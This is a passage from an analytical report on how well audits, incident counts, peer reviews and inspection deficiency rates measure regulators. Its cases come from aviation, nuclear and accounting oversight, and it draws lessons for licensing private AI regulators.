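ICAO meant its current system to keep scores more up to date. Under the previous one, it visited each country about once every six years, and critics could fairly call the result a snapshot. ICAO now updates a score whenever it verifies a change. But it completed only 36 full audits in 2022–2024, along with six narrower ones and 15 missions to check corrections. At 12 full audits a year, covering every member would take 16 years. ICAO chooses countries partly by risk, and it admits that demand exceeds what its staff can handle.

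Countries can also postpone ICAO's activities. Ten were postponed at their request in those three years, which ICAO calls a significant increase. A regulator that expects a bad result can keep its old score for longer by asking for a later date, and ICAO can only urge it to cooperate. Some requests may have innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff to prepare the documents. A government that licenses private AI regulators could avoid this problem by letting a licence lapse when its holder postpones an audit.

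The age of a score matters because scores often change substantially between audits. ICAO compared consecutive audits of the same countries and found 50 cases in which the score rose, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15.3. The average change in either direction was about 18 points, larger than the gap in scores between Europe and Eastern and Southern Africa. These changes probably come partly from real changes in the quality of oversight, which make old scores a poor guide, and partly from inconsistent auditing.

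ICAO takes the results as a sign that its audits improve oversight, since scores rose by 4.9 points on average. That is possible, but a split at least as uneven as the 50 rises and 39 falls would occur nearly 30% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. Countries that know the questions in advance may also get better at answering them.

### Preparing for the audit

The score has long been a target as well as a measurement. In 2016 ICAO had a global target for countries to score above 60%, and 61% of them had met it. Governments and the press treat the score as an exam result. When Nigeria's regulator scored 70% in 2023, Aviation Metric reported that it had failed to reach a pass mark of 75%.

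Nigeria's score then rose to 91.45% after an ICAO mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. ICAO verified that the country had corrected many of the faults found in 2023, so some real improvement is likely. But such a mission mainly revisits the questions that a country failed, and may miss faults that have appeared elsewhere in the system since the audit. It therefore has much more opportunity to raise a score than to lower it. The gain of 21 points in under three years probably overstates how much Nigerian oversight improved.

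ICAO's auditors have found more direct evidence of regulators tailoring their work to the audit. They report that in air navigation, national regulators often write technical guidance that mirrors the audit questions, although inspectors need checklists of specific things to verify. Such guidance usually leaves it unclear what an inspector should check, how to check it, and what result to expect. A regulator can therefore satisfy auditors that it has guidance even if that guidance is of little use to its inspectors.

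ICAO's newest questions, which apply to audits starting after July 1, 2025, are meant to give more weight to performance. For the questions on safety management, auditors assess how well a country's programme works in practice, although they still mark each question only satisfactory or not satisfactory. The change should make it harder to pass on paperwork alone, but it requires more judgement from auditors, and ICAO expects to adjust the method after trials.

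## Air traffic near-miss reports: learning from them and judging by them

ICAO's auditors check whether a country has a system for finding hazards. Such a system relies heavily on pilots and air traffic controllers reporting their own mistakes, and they have less reason to be candid once a report counts against them. US air traffic control has had trouble both recording errors accurately and learning from its records. Managers at Dallas–Fort Worth recorded controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as non-events. At Reagan National Airport, near Washington, the FAA had many records of close encounters and did not act on them before a collision killed 67 people in January 2025.

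### How penalties distort reports

The number of near-misses a regulator hears about depends on two things:

reported near-misses = actual near-misses × share reported

Suppose an airport has 1,000 near-misses a year and staff report 30% of them, so the regulator sees 300. If the regulator starts penalizing staff for near-misses and the share reported falls to 15%, it will see 150. If it then drops the penalties and the share rises to 45%, it will see 450. Flying is equally safe throughout, but someone who sees only the reports can't tell either change from a real change in safety.

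The reports that stop being filed are also likely to be the most useful ones. A controller who misheard a pilot, or was too tired to notice a conflict, may be the only person who knows it, and has the most to lose by admitting it. The remaining reports will mostly be about other people's mistakes. Organizations have the same incentive to stay quiet when their licence depends on the number of incidents they report.

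### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation were not sharing information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The FAA provides most of the funding, but NASA runs the system. NASA (2021) lists four principles: reporting is voluntary, confidential, independent and non-punitive.

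A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can report it to NASA. NASA removes the names of people and companies and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. The FAA promises not to use the report to discipline anyone. If the agency learns of the violation another way, it can still take action against the pilot, but it treats the report as a sign of a "constructive attitude" and waives the penalty.

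According to NASA, the protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of these to the authorities with the names attached.

The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to be honest, and AOPA notes that many file for that reason. It also makes the number of reports a poor measure of safety, because stricter enforcement could lead pilots to file more reports even if they made no more mistakes. A government could not use the published reports to rank airlines either, because NASA has removed the airlines' names. NASA (2017) says the system is not intended for accountability or enforcement. Pilots report candidly largely because the reports can't be used to judge anyone, so a government that wants to judge needs other evidence.

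### Misclassified errors at Dallas–Fort Worth

The FAA counted "operational errors", in which a controller let aircraft come closer than 90% of the required minimum separation. Near a large airport, that minimum is usually 3 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The FAA set yearly limits for serious errors, and reducing errors was one of 30 targets that affected the pay of most of its employees. The FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating it, so it was counting its own mistakes.

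In 2005 the Transportation Department's Inspector General confirmed a whistleblower's complaint about the radar facility that guides aircraft into and out of Dallas–Fort Worth. For seven years, supervisors there had taken controllers' word for whether they had made an error, instead of replaying the recordings. The FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections.

The last unannounced inspection took place that June, according to *OIG Investigation* (Scovel, 2008), which followed further complaints. Scovel, by then the Inspector General, found that FAA safety officials had switched to sampling radar data at their own offices and asking the facility to assess itself. The facility reported "100% compliance".

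Managers at the facility were now replaying the recordings but reaching the wrong conclusions. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they misclassified 62 events, blaming pilots for 39 and calling the other 23 "non-events". Fifteen of the 62 were in the two most serious categories of operational error. Managers sometimes used data from whichever radar sensor showed enough separation, rather than from the one that fed the controller's screen. In other cases they decided that the controller and pilots had coordinated in time, when the recordings showed coordination only after the aircraft were too close.

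From March to July 2007, controllers were at fault in 8 of the 32 events (25%) that Dallas–Fort Worth blamed on pilots, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at similar facilities elsewhere. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large gap. However, investigators checked only a sample of the recordings from the other facilities, so they may have missed some errors there.

Scovel concluded that the misclassification was intentional but could not identify a specific motive. He found no evidence that performance pay was the reason. Pay rises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of its 30 targets, which one facility could hardly influence. Two managers said they thought it was their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, however, said managers had misclassified events to record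 fewer errors.

The Dallas–Fort Worth case therefore shows that managers may distort a measure even when they have little money at stake, not that bonuses corrupt one. The quality assurance manager, who was supposed to catch errors, reported to the people whose record would suffer from any errors found. In August 2007 the FAA named the facility the best large one in its region, partly because of its low error count. The accident record contained no sign of the problem either, since the airport had gone more than ten years without a serious accident.

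The false records also made the data less useful for learning. Managers had no reason to retrain a controller whose error they had attributed to a pilot. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction over misclassified events.

### Why recorded errors rose by half in 2010

The FAA later introduced a programme that let controllers report their own errors without punishment. Recorded operational errors then rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed most of the rise to better reporting. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) concluded that some of the rise reflected a real increase in errors.

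The Inspector General's best evidence came from the centres that control high-altitude traffic, which had used automatic detection for years. Their errors should not have risen much if controllers had merely become more forthcoming. The office also found that 147 of the additional errors were landings in Southern California. These had been legal under a waiver until the FAA's safety oversight office revoked it and reclassified them. Subtracting both groups from the total gives the figure for all other facilities:

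| Recorded operational errors | 2009 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| Reclassified landings | 0 | 147 | – |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |
| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | +53% |

Once the reclassified landings are removed, errors rose almost as fast at the centres with long-established automatic detection as everywhere else. This supports the Inspector General's position more strongly than the 53% total does. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the FAA had also introduced better replay tools and become stricter about whether pilots repeated instructions correctly, which could have raised the count at every kind of facility. A Department of Transportation document on management challenges acknowledged that the cause was unclear.

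The most serious errors, which should be harder to overlook, rose from 37 to 43 and then to 55 in 2011. The first increase could easily be chance, and the second is only slightly stronger evidence of a real rise.

Classification decisions also affected the 2011 total of 1,895, which seemed to show that errors had levelled off. The FAA had left out 157 take-offs and landings at Charlotte, North Carolina, made while part of a disabled airliner was inside the runway's protected area. Staff had first recorded each one as an incident, but senior officials decided that safety had not been compromised. Including them would have raised the total to 2,052. Neither total seems quite right, because one leaves out the problem with the disabled airliner and the other counts it 157 times.

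In 2011 the FAA adopted a different measure:

risk rate = high-risk losses of separation / all losses of separation × 1,000

The goal was a rate of 20 or less, and the result was 24.5. This measure doesn't punish staff for reporting minor events, but it has a serious flaw, because the rate also depends on how many minor losses are reported. With 40 high-risk losses among 2,000, the rate is 20 for every 1,000 losses. If staff report twice as many losses and the number of high-risk ones stays the same, the rate falls to 10 and the FAA appears to have halved the risk. If controllers instead prevent half of the minor losses, the rate nearly doubles.

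About half of the controllers' confidential reports described events that facility managers had not otherwise known about. The Inspector General wanted the FAA to add any losses of separation in these reports to the official count. The FAA objected on legal and technical grounds. A more complete count would have been valuable, but controllers might have become less candid if their reports had worsened their facility's record.

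### Close encounters at Reagan National

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided at about 278 feet over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Reagan National. The helicopter was following a route along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33, which the jet was using.

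Within six weeks the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US air accidents, had counted earlier close encounters between airliners and helicopters. Its report, *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), covers 944,179 commercial flights into and out of the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. An airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about once every 62 flights. In 85 of these cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

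Investigators found evidence in several other systems, as NTSB chair Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress:

| Source | What it recorded | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline safety programmes | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 1.5 |
| Radar records | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |
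| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | Instructions to pilots to change their rate of climb or descent | 15 |
| Automated FAA risk system | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 feet | 390 |

These figures are less alarming than they look because most of the 390 monthly encounters were probably legal. Controllers at Reagan National routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, a procedure with no minimum distance. The encounters also clustered in several places, only one of which was the site of the collision. The FAA could have used the data to decide where to look, but not to estimate how likely a collision was.

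The FAA had access to nearly all of the data. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy attributes this to reviewers judging events subjectively, and mostly by whether anyone had broken a rule. That was a poor test because the procedure itself allowed aircraft to come so close. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close." According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the FAA started a process in 2022 for examining what made such encounters dangerous, but withdrew it for revision after three months.

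Other organisations had only part of the evidence. PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports but could not see the radar data. The Army did not take part in the national data-sharing programme, and pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. The programme's data showed some risk farther from the airport but had a gap closer in, because cockpit systems do not issue avoidance instructions to aircraft descending below 900 feet.

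Controllers in the airport's tower had understood the danger for years. After a near-miss in 2013 between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area, a group of them proposed moving or eliminating that part of the route. Members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA did neither. The group also suggested marking danger areas, or "hotspots", on the helicopter charts, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for movements on the ground. The FAA removed that part of the route about six weeks after the collision.

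Fear of reporting does not seem to have been the main problem in the tower. Controllers told investigators they felt comfortable raising concerns, and they sent the FAA 520 confidential reports about the airport between 2011 and August 2023. Elsewhere in the air traffic organization, some staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

The first cause listed in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* is the FAA's decision to put the helicopter route so close to a runway approach. The report also faults the FAA for failing to review the routes and available data or act on recommendations, and for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also lists as causes the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airplane, the tower's workload, and the Army's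 failure to warn pilots about altimeter errors. Skores and Muntean reported for CNN that Homendy summed up the main criticism as "for years, no one listened".

A government judging the FAA by its official count of near midair collisions from these alerts would have given it a perfect score. The kind of alert level ICAO recommends might not have helped, because the encounters had been frequent for so long that they were normal.

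### Four possible remedies

One remedy is to separate learning from judging. A body like NASA would collect confidential reports, and the government would judge overseers on inspections and other evidence. But the people who could remove a hazard may then never hear about it. At Reagan National, helicopter operators mostly did not know they were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. Confidentiality would also be harder to protect in AI, where there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess which one a report described. A confidential body could still warn people about the hazard without saying who made the mistake, though some reports would lose much of their value.

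Governments could also judge overseers by how they respond to reports instead of how many they receive. They might measure how long an overseer takes to investigate a warning, or how often it gives a reasoned answer to a proposed fix. These measures would have exposed the FAA's handling of the helicopter route. But an overseer can carry out reviews as a formality. Managers at Dallas–Fort Worth completed more than 200 reviews in ten weeks of 2006, and FAA staff did review the alerts at Reagan National.

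Outsiders would therefore have to recheck some of the closed cases. If an overseer gets 25% of its cases wrong, as Dallas–Fort Worth did with the events it blamed on pilots, a random sample of 20 will contain five mistakes on average, and at least one 99.7% of the time. At an error rate of 3%, the average is 0.6. Even a sample this small would usually be enough to tell the two error rates apart, provided that the evidence still exists, and the FAA generally destroyed radar data after 45 days.

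A third option is to forgive mistakes and punish only concealment. The reporting system's waiver already comes close to this, and the five-year rule prevents people from using it repeatedly. But concealment is hard to prove. Even with recordings and more than 60 interviews, Scovel acknowledged that someone might see the Dallas–Fort Worth managers as negligent or incompetent instead. The rule could also reward people for not looking, since supervisors who never replay a recording have nothing to conceal. An overseer would need a duty to look for problems as well as to disclose them. The penalty would also have to be serious. The FAA put three of the Dallas–Fort Worth managers on performance improvement plans after the 2005 investigation, and the underreporting continued.

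Finally, computers could count close encounters from radar data. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, which would let outsiders count them too. Unlike the number of reports people file, a radar count doesn't fall when people fear punishment, and the easiest way to reduce it is to keep aircraft farther apart. But making helicopters wait to keep them apart adds to controllers' workload.

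People still have to decide which alerts matter. In 2013 the FAA was investigating automatic alerts from airport-area radar only when aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. It expected a full review to add 600 to 900 reports a day, or roughly 40 to 55 for each of its 16 investigators. Automatic counts also show little about causes, and confidential reports are most useful for understanding those.

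Distance is only a partial measure of danger, even in aviation. In an FAA study, *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, Bailey (2012) cautioned that error rates do not directly measure safety risk and proposed measuring how often controllers and pilots resolve a loss of separation before it becomes more serious. Still, distance is easy to define and hard to dispute. AI developers, some of whom must now report certain incidents by law, have no comparable unit for how close a model came to causing a catastrophe.

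## Peer review of nuclear regulators and Japan before Fukushima

A government can ask experienced regulators from other countries to judge its own regulator, even when nobody can measure how close a system came to disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has organized these reviews for nuclear regulators since 2006 through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service. An IAEA team reviewed Japan's regulator in June 2007 and found it effectively independent. After an earthquake and tsunami led to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster in March 2011, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured the regulator.

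### How a review works

A government usually asks for a review two or three years ahead. Its regulator then answers the IAEA's questionnaires, attaches evidence, compares the answers with IAEA safety standards and drafts a plan to fix any weaknesses. This self-assessment usually takes more than nine months. The visiting team receives the results two months before it arrives.

The team typically has 12 to 21 experts, most of them senior regulators, and stays for 9 to 15 days. Its members read documents, interview staff and watch the regulator at work, including at nuclear sites. The host comments on the draft report. The IAEA suggests a follow-up visit two to four years later to check how the host has responded. In 2024, for example, seven regulators and three IAEA staff spent seven days checking Britain's response to 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions from 2019, according to World Nuclear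 News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*.

The team measures the regulator against the IAEA's standards, which set out what a country's laws and regulator need. The version in force in 2007 required, among other things, that inspectors be able to enter a plant at any time and that the regulator be effectively independent of anyone promoting nuclear power. A "recommendation" concerns one of these requirements. A "suggestion" is an improvement not essential to meeting them, and a "good practice" is something the host does better than most other countries.

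The IAEA gives no score because it regards the review as a way for regulators to learn from each other, and it accepts that countries organize regulation differently. Its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) opens with a warning that the number of findings does not measure a regulator's quality and should not be used to compare countries. This is sensible advice, because reviews can differ in scope. Japan received 10 recommendations in 2007 and Britain received 24 in 2019, but the British review covered 15 regulatory bodies, while the Japanese one covered only the regulation of nuclear power plants. The United States received two in 2010, according to the NRC.

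The IAEA's reviews don't give a score, so a government can't write a pass mark into a licence, although it could with ICAO's percentages for aviation regulators. The IAEA still describes its reviews as an adequate indicator of how effective a country's oversight is.

### What the 2007 team saw in Japan

Ten experts from nine countries, led by André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, spent six days reviewing the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Some of them spent one day at a nuclear plant. The review did not cover radiation protection, and emergency preparedness was not among its eight subject areas.

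The team listed 17 good practices. It praised Japan for updating its laws after incidents, for investigating major events thoroughly and for NISA's communication with the public. Three other parts of the report look more important after Fukushima.

The first concerns NISA's independence. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear energy. The team noted that the law required the minister to put safety first, and it concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency. It suggested only that legislation could make this clearer. The team also reported that many NISA officials made their careers in the ministry and moved between its departments every few years. It worried that this rotation would cause NISA to lose expertise, but did not discuss how it might affect officials' willingness to upset the industry.

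If anything, the team thought NISA was too hard on operators. It had the impression that NISA overruled them instead of listening, and it suggested building more mutual trust.

The second concerns severe accidents, which are worse than a plant is designed to handle. Japan had no legal rules for them because the authorities considered the plants safe enough. NISA had strongly urged companies to prepare, but any measures they took were voluntary. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach to such accidents.

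The team was much firmer on inspections. Inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but the law let them inspect only at set times. Outside those times, they sometimes relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended that NISA make sure its inspectors could inspect, interview staff and ask for documents at any time.

### What the parliamentary inquiry found

The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) was the first independent commission set up by Japan's parliament. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission's ten members held 900 hours of hearings. They described the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, as "regulatory capture" and concluded that the disaster resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO (quoted in Common Dreams, 2012).

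Part of the evidence came from earthquake checks that NISA ordered in 2006, which required companies to report by 2009 on whether their plants could withstand earthquakes. TEPCO submitted incomplete interim reports in June 2009 and privately decided to finish the work in 2016. NISA told TEPCO that a lot of work remained, but by March 2011 the company had done none of it on Fukushima's first three reactors. The commission also criticized NISA for leaving some safety requirements voluntary, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It argued that power companies had lobbied through their national federation to avoid, weaken or delay measures that might interrupt their plants' operation.

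The 2007 team had interviewed that federation but had only an afternoon for the meeting. It had also planned to hear from local governments and campaign groups, but neither appears in its list of visits.

### Did the review miss the problem, soften it or go unheeded?

The peer review team did not detect that the nuclear industry had captured Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The team checked whether NISA was separate from the body promoting nuclear power, but did not establish whether NISA could make a company do something expensive. Some of the evidence did not exist yet, because the earthquake reports were not due for another two years.

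The review team played down the problem of severe accidents. It knew that Japan had no binding rules on them, but still chose its milder category of finding. Politeness may not be the only reason, because the passages it cited from the IAEA standard covered safety assessment only in general terms. The team might have made a stricter finding if the standard had been stricter.

A Japanese regulator who assisted the next IAEA team, in January 2016, said that Japan had never acted on the advice about inspections (Claims Journal, 2016). NISA was not solely to blame, since the government had replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012. Thirteen years after the original recommendation, a follow-up team reported that Japan had strengthened its inspections (IAEA, 2020).

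The soft finding on severe accidents was probably the most harmful of the three, because the Fukushima plant was badly prepared for both a large tsunami and a severe accident. But a firmer recommendation might have been ignored, like the one on inspections. Peer review may also work best for the regulators that need it least, because a captured regulator is the least likely to act on criticism.

Japan never invited the IAEA back before the accident to check on the 2007 findings. A follow-up at the usual interval would have taken place between mid-2009 and mid-2011, when the earthquake reports were overdue. The team might not have noticed the delay, because follow-ups focus on earlier findings and the 2007 report contained none about the earthquake checks.

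### The Nuclear Energy Agency's attempt to measure regulators

While the IAEA was developing its reviews, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, tried to measure regulators with numbers. It began work on regulatory effectiveness in 1998, and its *Improving Nuclear Regulation* (2009) collects the results.

The agency distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a regulator's own work, from indirect ones, which use the safety record of the plants it oversees. Indirect indicators, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, are closer to what the public cares about, but it is hard to tell how much of a plant's record is due to the regulator. Direct indicators avoid this problem but do not measure whether anyone is safer.

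A task group drew up 32 direct indicators and tested them for a year with regulators from Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. NISA took part for Japan. Each regulator chose which indicators to try and could adapt them.

| What an effective regulator does | Number of indicators | Example from the pilot | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensures that plants are acceptably safe | 8 | Share of planned inspections carried out | Ignores the quality of inspections |
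| Keeps its staff competent | 4 | Average experience of technical staff | Ignores skills that recruits bring with them |
| Acts to prevent safety from declining | 4 | Share of research projects on schedule | Ignores whether the research is any good |
| Works efficiently and keeps public confidence | 10 | Share of decisions issued on time | Ignores the quality of decisions |
| Keeps improving | 6 | Share of planned internal audits carried out | Some versions require a formal quality system |

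The group found most of the indicators useful for planning work, allocating staff and spotting delays. It recommended that countries use them, but only alongside qualitative assessments and indirect indicators. It conceded that efficiency was easier to measure than effectiveness, and that most of the indicators measured a regulator's output rather than its results. It warned against comparing countries, because their laws and definitions differ, and against letting quality fall to meet a numerical target.

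Four of the indicators were never tried in the pilot, including those on how a regulator responds to newly emerging issues and to accidents. These may be the most relevant ones for preventing disasters, but emerging issues are hard to define and accidents are rare. The group had also proposed counting the safety problems that a regulator found and the plant's operator had missed, which would have come much closer to measuring what the regulator adds. But the example reported for that indicator was the share of planned activities to promote compliance that the regulator had carried out.

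NISA could have scored well on several of these measures. Japanese law fixed the type and frequency of many inspections, so a high completion rate would mainly have shown that NISA followed its timetable. The agency marked the full results for official use only and did not publish them.

### What peers and indicators can each detect

Peer reviewers are better than indicators at judging a regulator's legal powers. A count of completed inspections would not have shown that Japanese inspectors lacked the authority to inspect at other times, but the visiting team found this out within a week. Peers can also judge competence by questioning staff about their decisions, whereas an indicator can only record qualifications, training or years of service.

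Indicators are better at detecting delay, because a regulator can update them every month. One of the 32 indicators tracked safety deficiencies that plants had not corrected within the required time. If NISA had published such a list and included the earthquake checks, anyone could have seen from 2009 that TEPCO was late with them. The list would only work if "late" were defined honestly, since a regulator that keeps extending its deadlines will have nothing overdue.

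Neither method is good at detecting capture. Peers can see who appoints and pays a regulator, but not the concessions it makes in private. The best evidence is probably the regulator's record in disputes, such as how often it has forced a company to spend money or stop operating. Reviewers could ask for the last ten disputes and check how each ended. A regulator with no disputes might oversee very cooperative companies, but it would need to explain why it had none.

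### Invited, diplomatic and infrequent

Critics can fairly object that the regulator's own government invites the reviewers, helps set the scope, is consulted on the team, and decides whether to publish the report. Britain's publication of its 2019 report was subject to ministers' agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019). The IAEA now asks governments to justify leaving anything out, and it can propose a review to a country that has not asked for one. The European Union goes further and requires its members to complete a peer review every ten years, according to NucNet's *The key role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*. Such a requirement prevents a weak regulator from avoiding review altogether, but it doesn't make the reviewers tougher.

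Reviewers also have reasons to be lenient, since their own agencies will be reviewed too. Lacoste's own country, France, had hosted the first full review a year before he led the one in Japan. The opinion article in Common Dreams argues that capture extends to the IAEA itself. In early 2012, while the inquiry was still under way, a different IAEA team again listed good practices at NISA.

A defender of peer review can reply that regulators are more open with colleagues than with prosecutors, and that peers sometimes criticize each other in public. The leader of the 2016 review team told reporters in Tokyo that Japan's inspection system was very complex and very rigid. On the same visit, IAEA (2016) praised the new regulator's independence but said it needed more technical competence. Diplomacy seems to affect how strongly reviewers word a finding more than whether they report it, so a government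 should read the details and give little weight to general praise.

The third objection, that reviews are infrequent, is the hardest to answer. The IAEA carried out 149 missions between 2006 and 2024, or about eight a year worldwide. If a regulator starts to deteriorate at a random point in a ten-year cycle, the next review will be five years away on average. After Fukushima the agency's head promised an expanded programme of reviews, the American Nuclear Society reported. An old review may still describe laws and institutions accurately because they change slowly, but enforcement of a particular deadline can fail within months.

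A government that licenses private AI regulators could remove some of these weaknesses by choosing the reviewers itself, requiring a yearly visit and publishing every report. Finding suitable peers would be harder. The other private regulators would know the work best, but they would be competing for the same clients, so they would have less reason than national regulators to be polite and more reason to exaggerate a rival's faults.

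Reviews have become larger. A recent 12-day mission to China had a team of 24, including 20 senior regulators from 17 countries (Nuclear Engineering International, *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*). Japan hosted another mission from January 26 to February 6, 2026, and received the report on May 6 (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026).

Japan cited the result before the final report came out. In a statement to the IAEA's board on March 2, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) said the reviewers had observed "a highly independent regulator". That resembles the verdict on NISA in 2007, but it is better supported, because the government set up the new authority as an independent body and the authority has acted on the earlier criticism of its inspections.

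## Inspection deficiency rates for audit firms

The IAEA's reviewers visit by invitation and give no score, whereas US audit firms have a permanent inspectorate that chooses which audits to inspect, inspects the largest firms every year and must publish its results. Its best-known statistic is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. The rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in the latest inspections, but critics doubt that their audits improved that much in one year.

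### Auditors as private regulators

A US public company must hire an outside auditor to check its accounts. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch to another firm. AI developers would have much the same relationship with Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, although an auditor does not write the rules and cannot fine its client. Auditors have a similar reason to be lenient. According to *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, an auditor that criticizes a client's financial controls is more likely to be dismissed.

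US auditors used to supervise themselves through peer review. After the accounting scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It is a nonprofit corporation that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year and other firms at least every three years.

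### What a Part I.A deficiency means

Inspectors review audits that a firm has finished. They spend about a week reading the working papers, in which auditors record what they tested and found, and questioning the people who did the work. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* describes the inspectors as experienced former auditors.

PCAOB inspectors check only parts of each audit, mainly the complex or important areas and those where auditors often make mistakes. In 2025 they examined revenue in 51 of 64 Deloitte audits (PCAOB, *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP*, 2026). An audit goes into Part I.A of the firm's public report if the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's accounts or financial reporting controls. In one of Deloitte's three deficient audits, the auditors had not tested any controls over the prices a company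 used to record revenue in some of its business units.

A company's accounts may be correct even if its audit was deficient. Inspectors often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not the company's books. The PCAOB separately lists audits in which an inspection led a company to correct its accounts or an auditor to change its opinion on the company's controls. Deloitte had no such audits in 2025.

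Inspectors grade the auditor's work, not the client's accounts, so a careless audit of an honest company counts against the auditor. This avoids much of the attribution problem that makes aviation accidents a poor measure of aviation regulators. The client still has some effect on the result, because a messy company is harder to audit well than a simple one.

The public sees only part of what inspectors find. Criticisms of a firm's overall quality control go into Part II of the report, which the PCAOB must keep secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. That gives firms a strong reason to act, but a client choosing an auditor cannot compare firms on what may be their most important weaknesses.

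### Deficiency rates since 2020

Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 29% of audits in 2020 and 34% in 2021, according to CFO Brew's *Audit quality improved in 2024* (2025). The rate reached 46% in 2023 and fell to 39% in 2024. The figures for the largest firms come from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026), and those for small firms from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*.

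| Inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Small firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 67% | 61% | – |

Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reported that inspectors faulted about half of the audits they examined in 2024 at eight mid-sized firms. PCAOB staff published their overview of the 2025 inspections in October 2026, and *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) described continued improvement across a broad range of firms.

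Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Deloitte's 5% and KPMG's 13%, for example, are three and eight deficient audits out of 64 inspected at each firm. The gap between KPMG and BDO is probably not due to chance, but it may partly reflect which companies they audit and which of those audits the PCAOB chose to inspect.

### How selection can separate two equally good firms

The PCAOB warns that the audits it inspects are not a representative sample and that results are not necessarily comparable over time or between firms. It deliberately targets riskier audits. Of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected in 2025, it chose 48 because of their risk and 12 at random, and a special team working on emerging topics chose the other four.

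Suppose that two firms each have 100 clients with complicated accounts and 400 with simple ones. Both do deficient work on 40% of the complicated audits and 10% of the simple ones, so both have a true deficiency rate of 16%. The PCAOB inspects 60 audits at each firm but chooses a different mix:

| | Complicated audits inspected | Simple audits inspected | Expected deficient audits | Published rate |
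|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 45 | 15 | 18 + 1.5 = 19.5 | 32.5% |
| Firm B | 15 | 45 | 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 | 17.5% |

Firm A appears nearly twice as bad as Firm B, and both appear worse than they are. A firm's rate could also rise from one year to the next only because inspectors became better at spotting risky audits.

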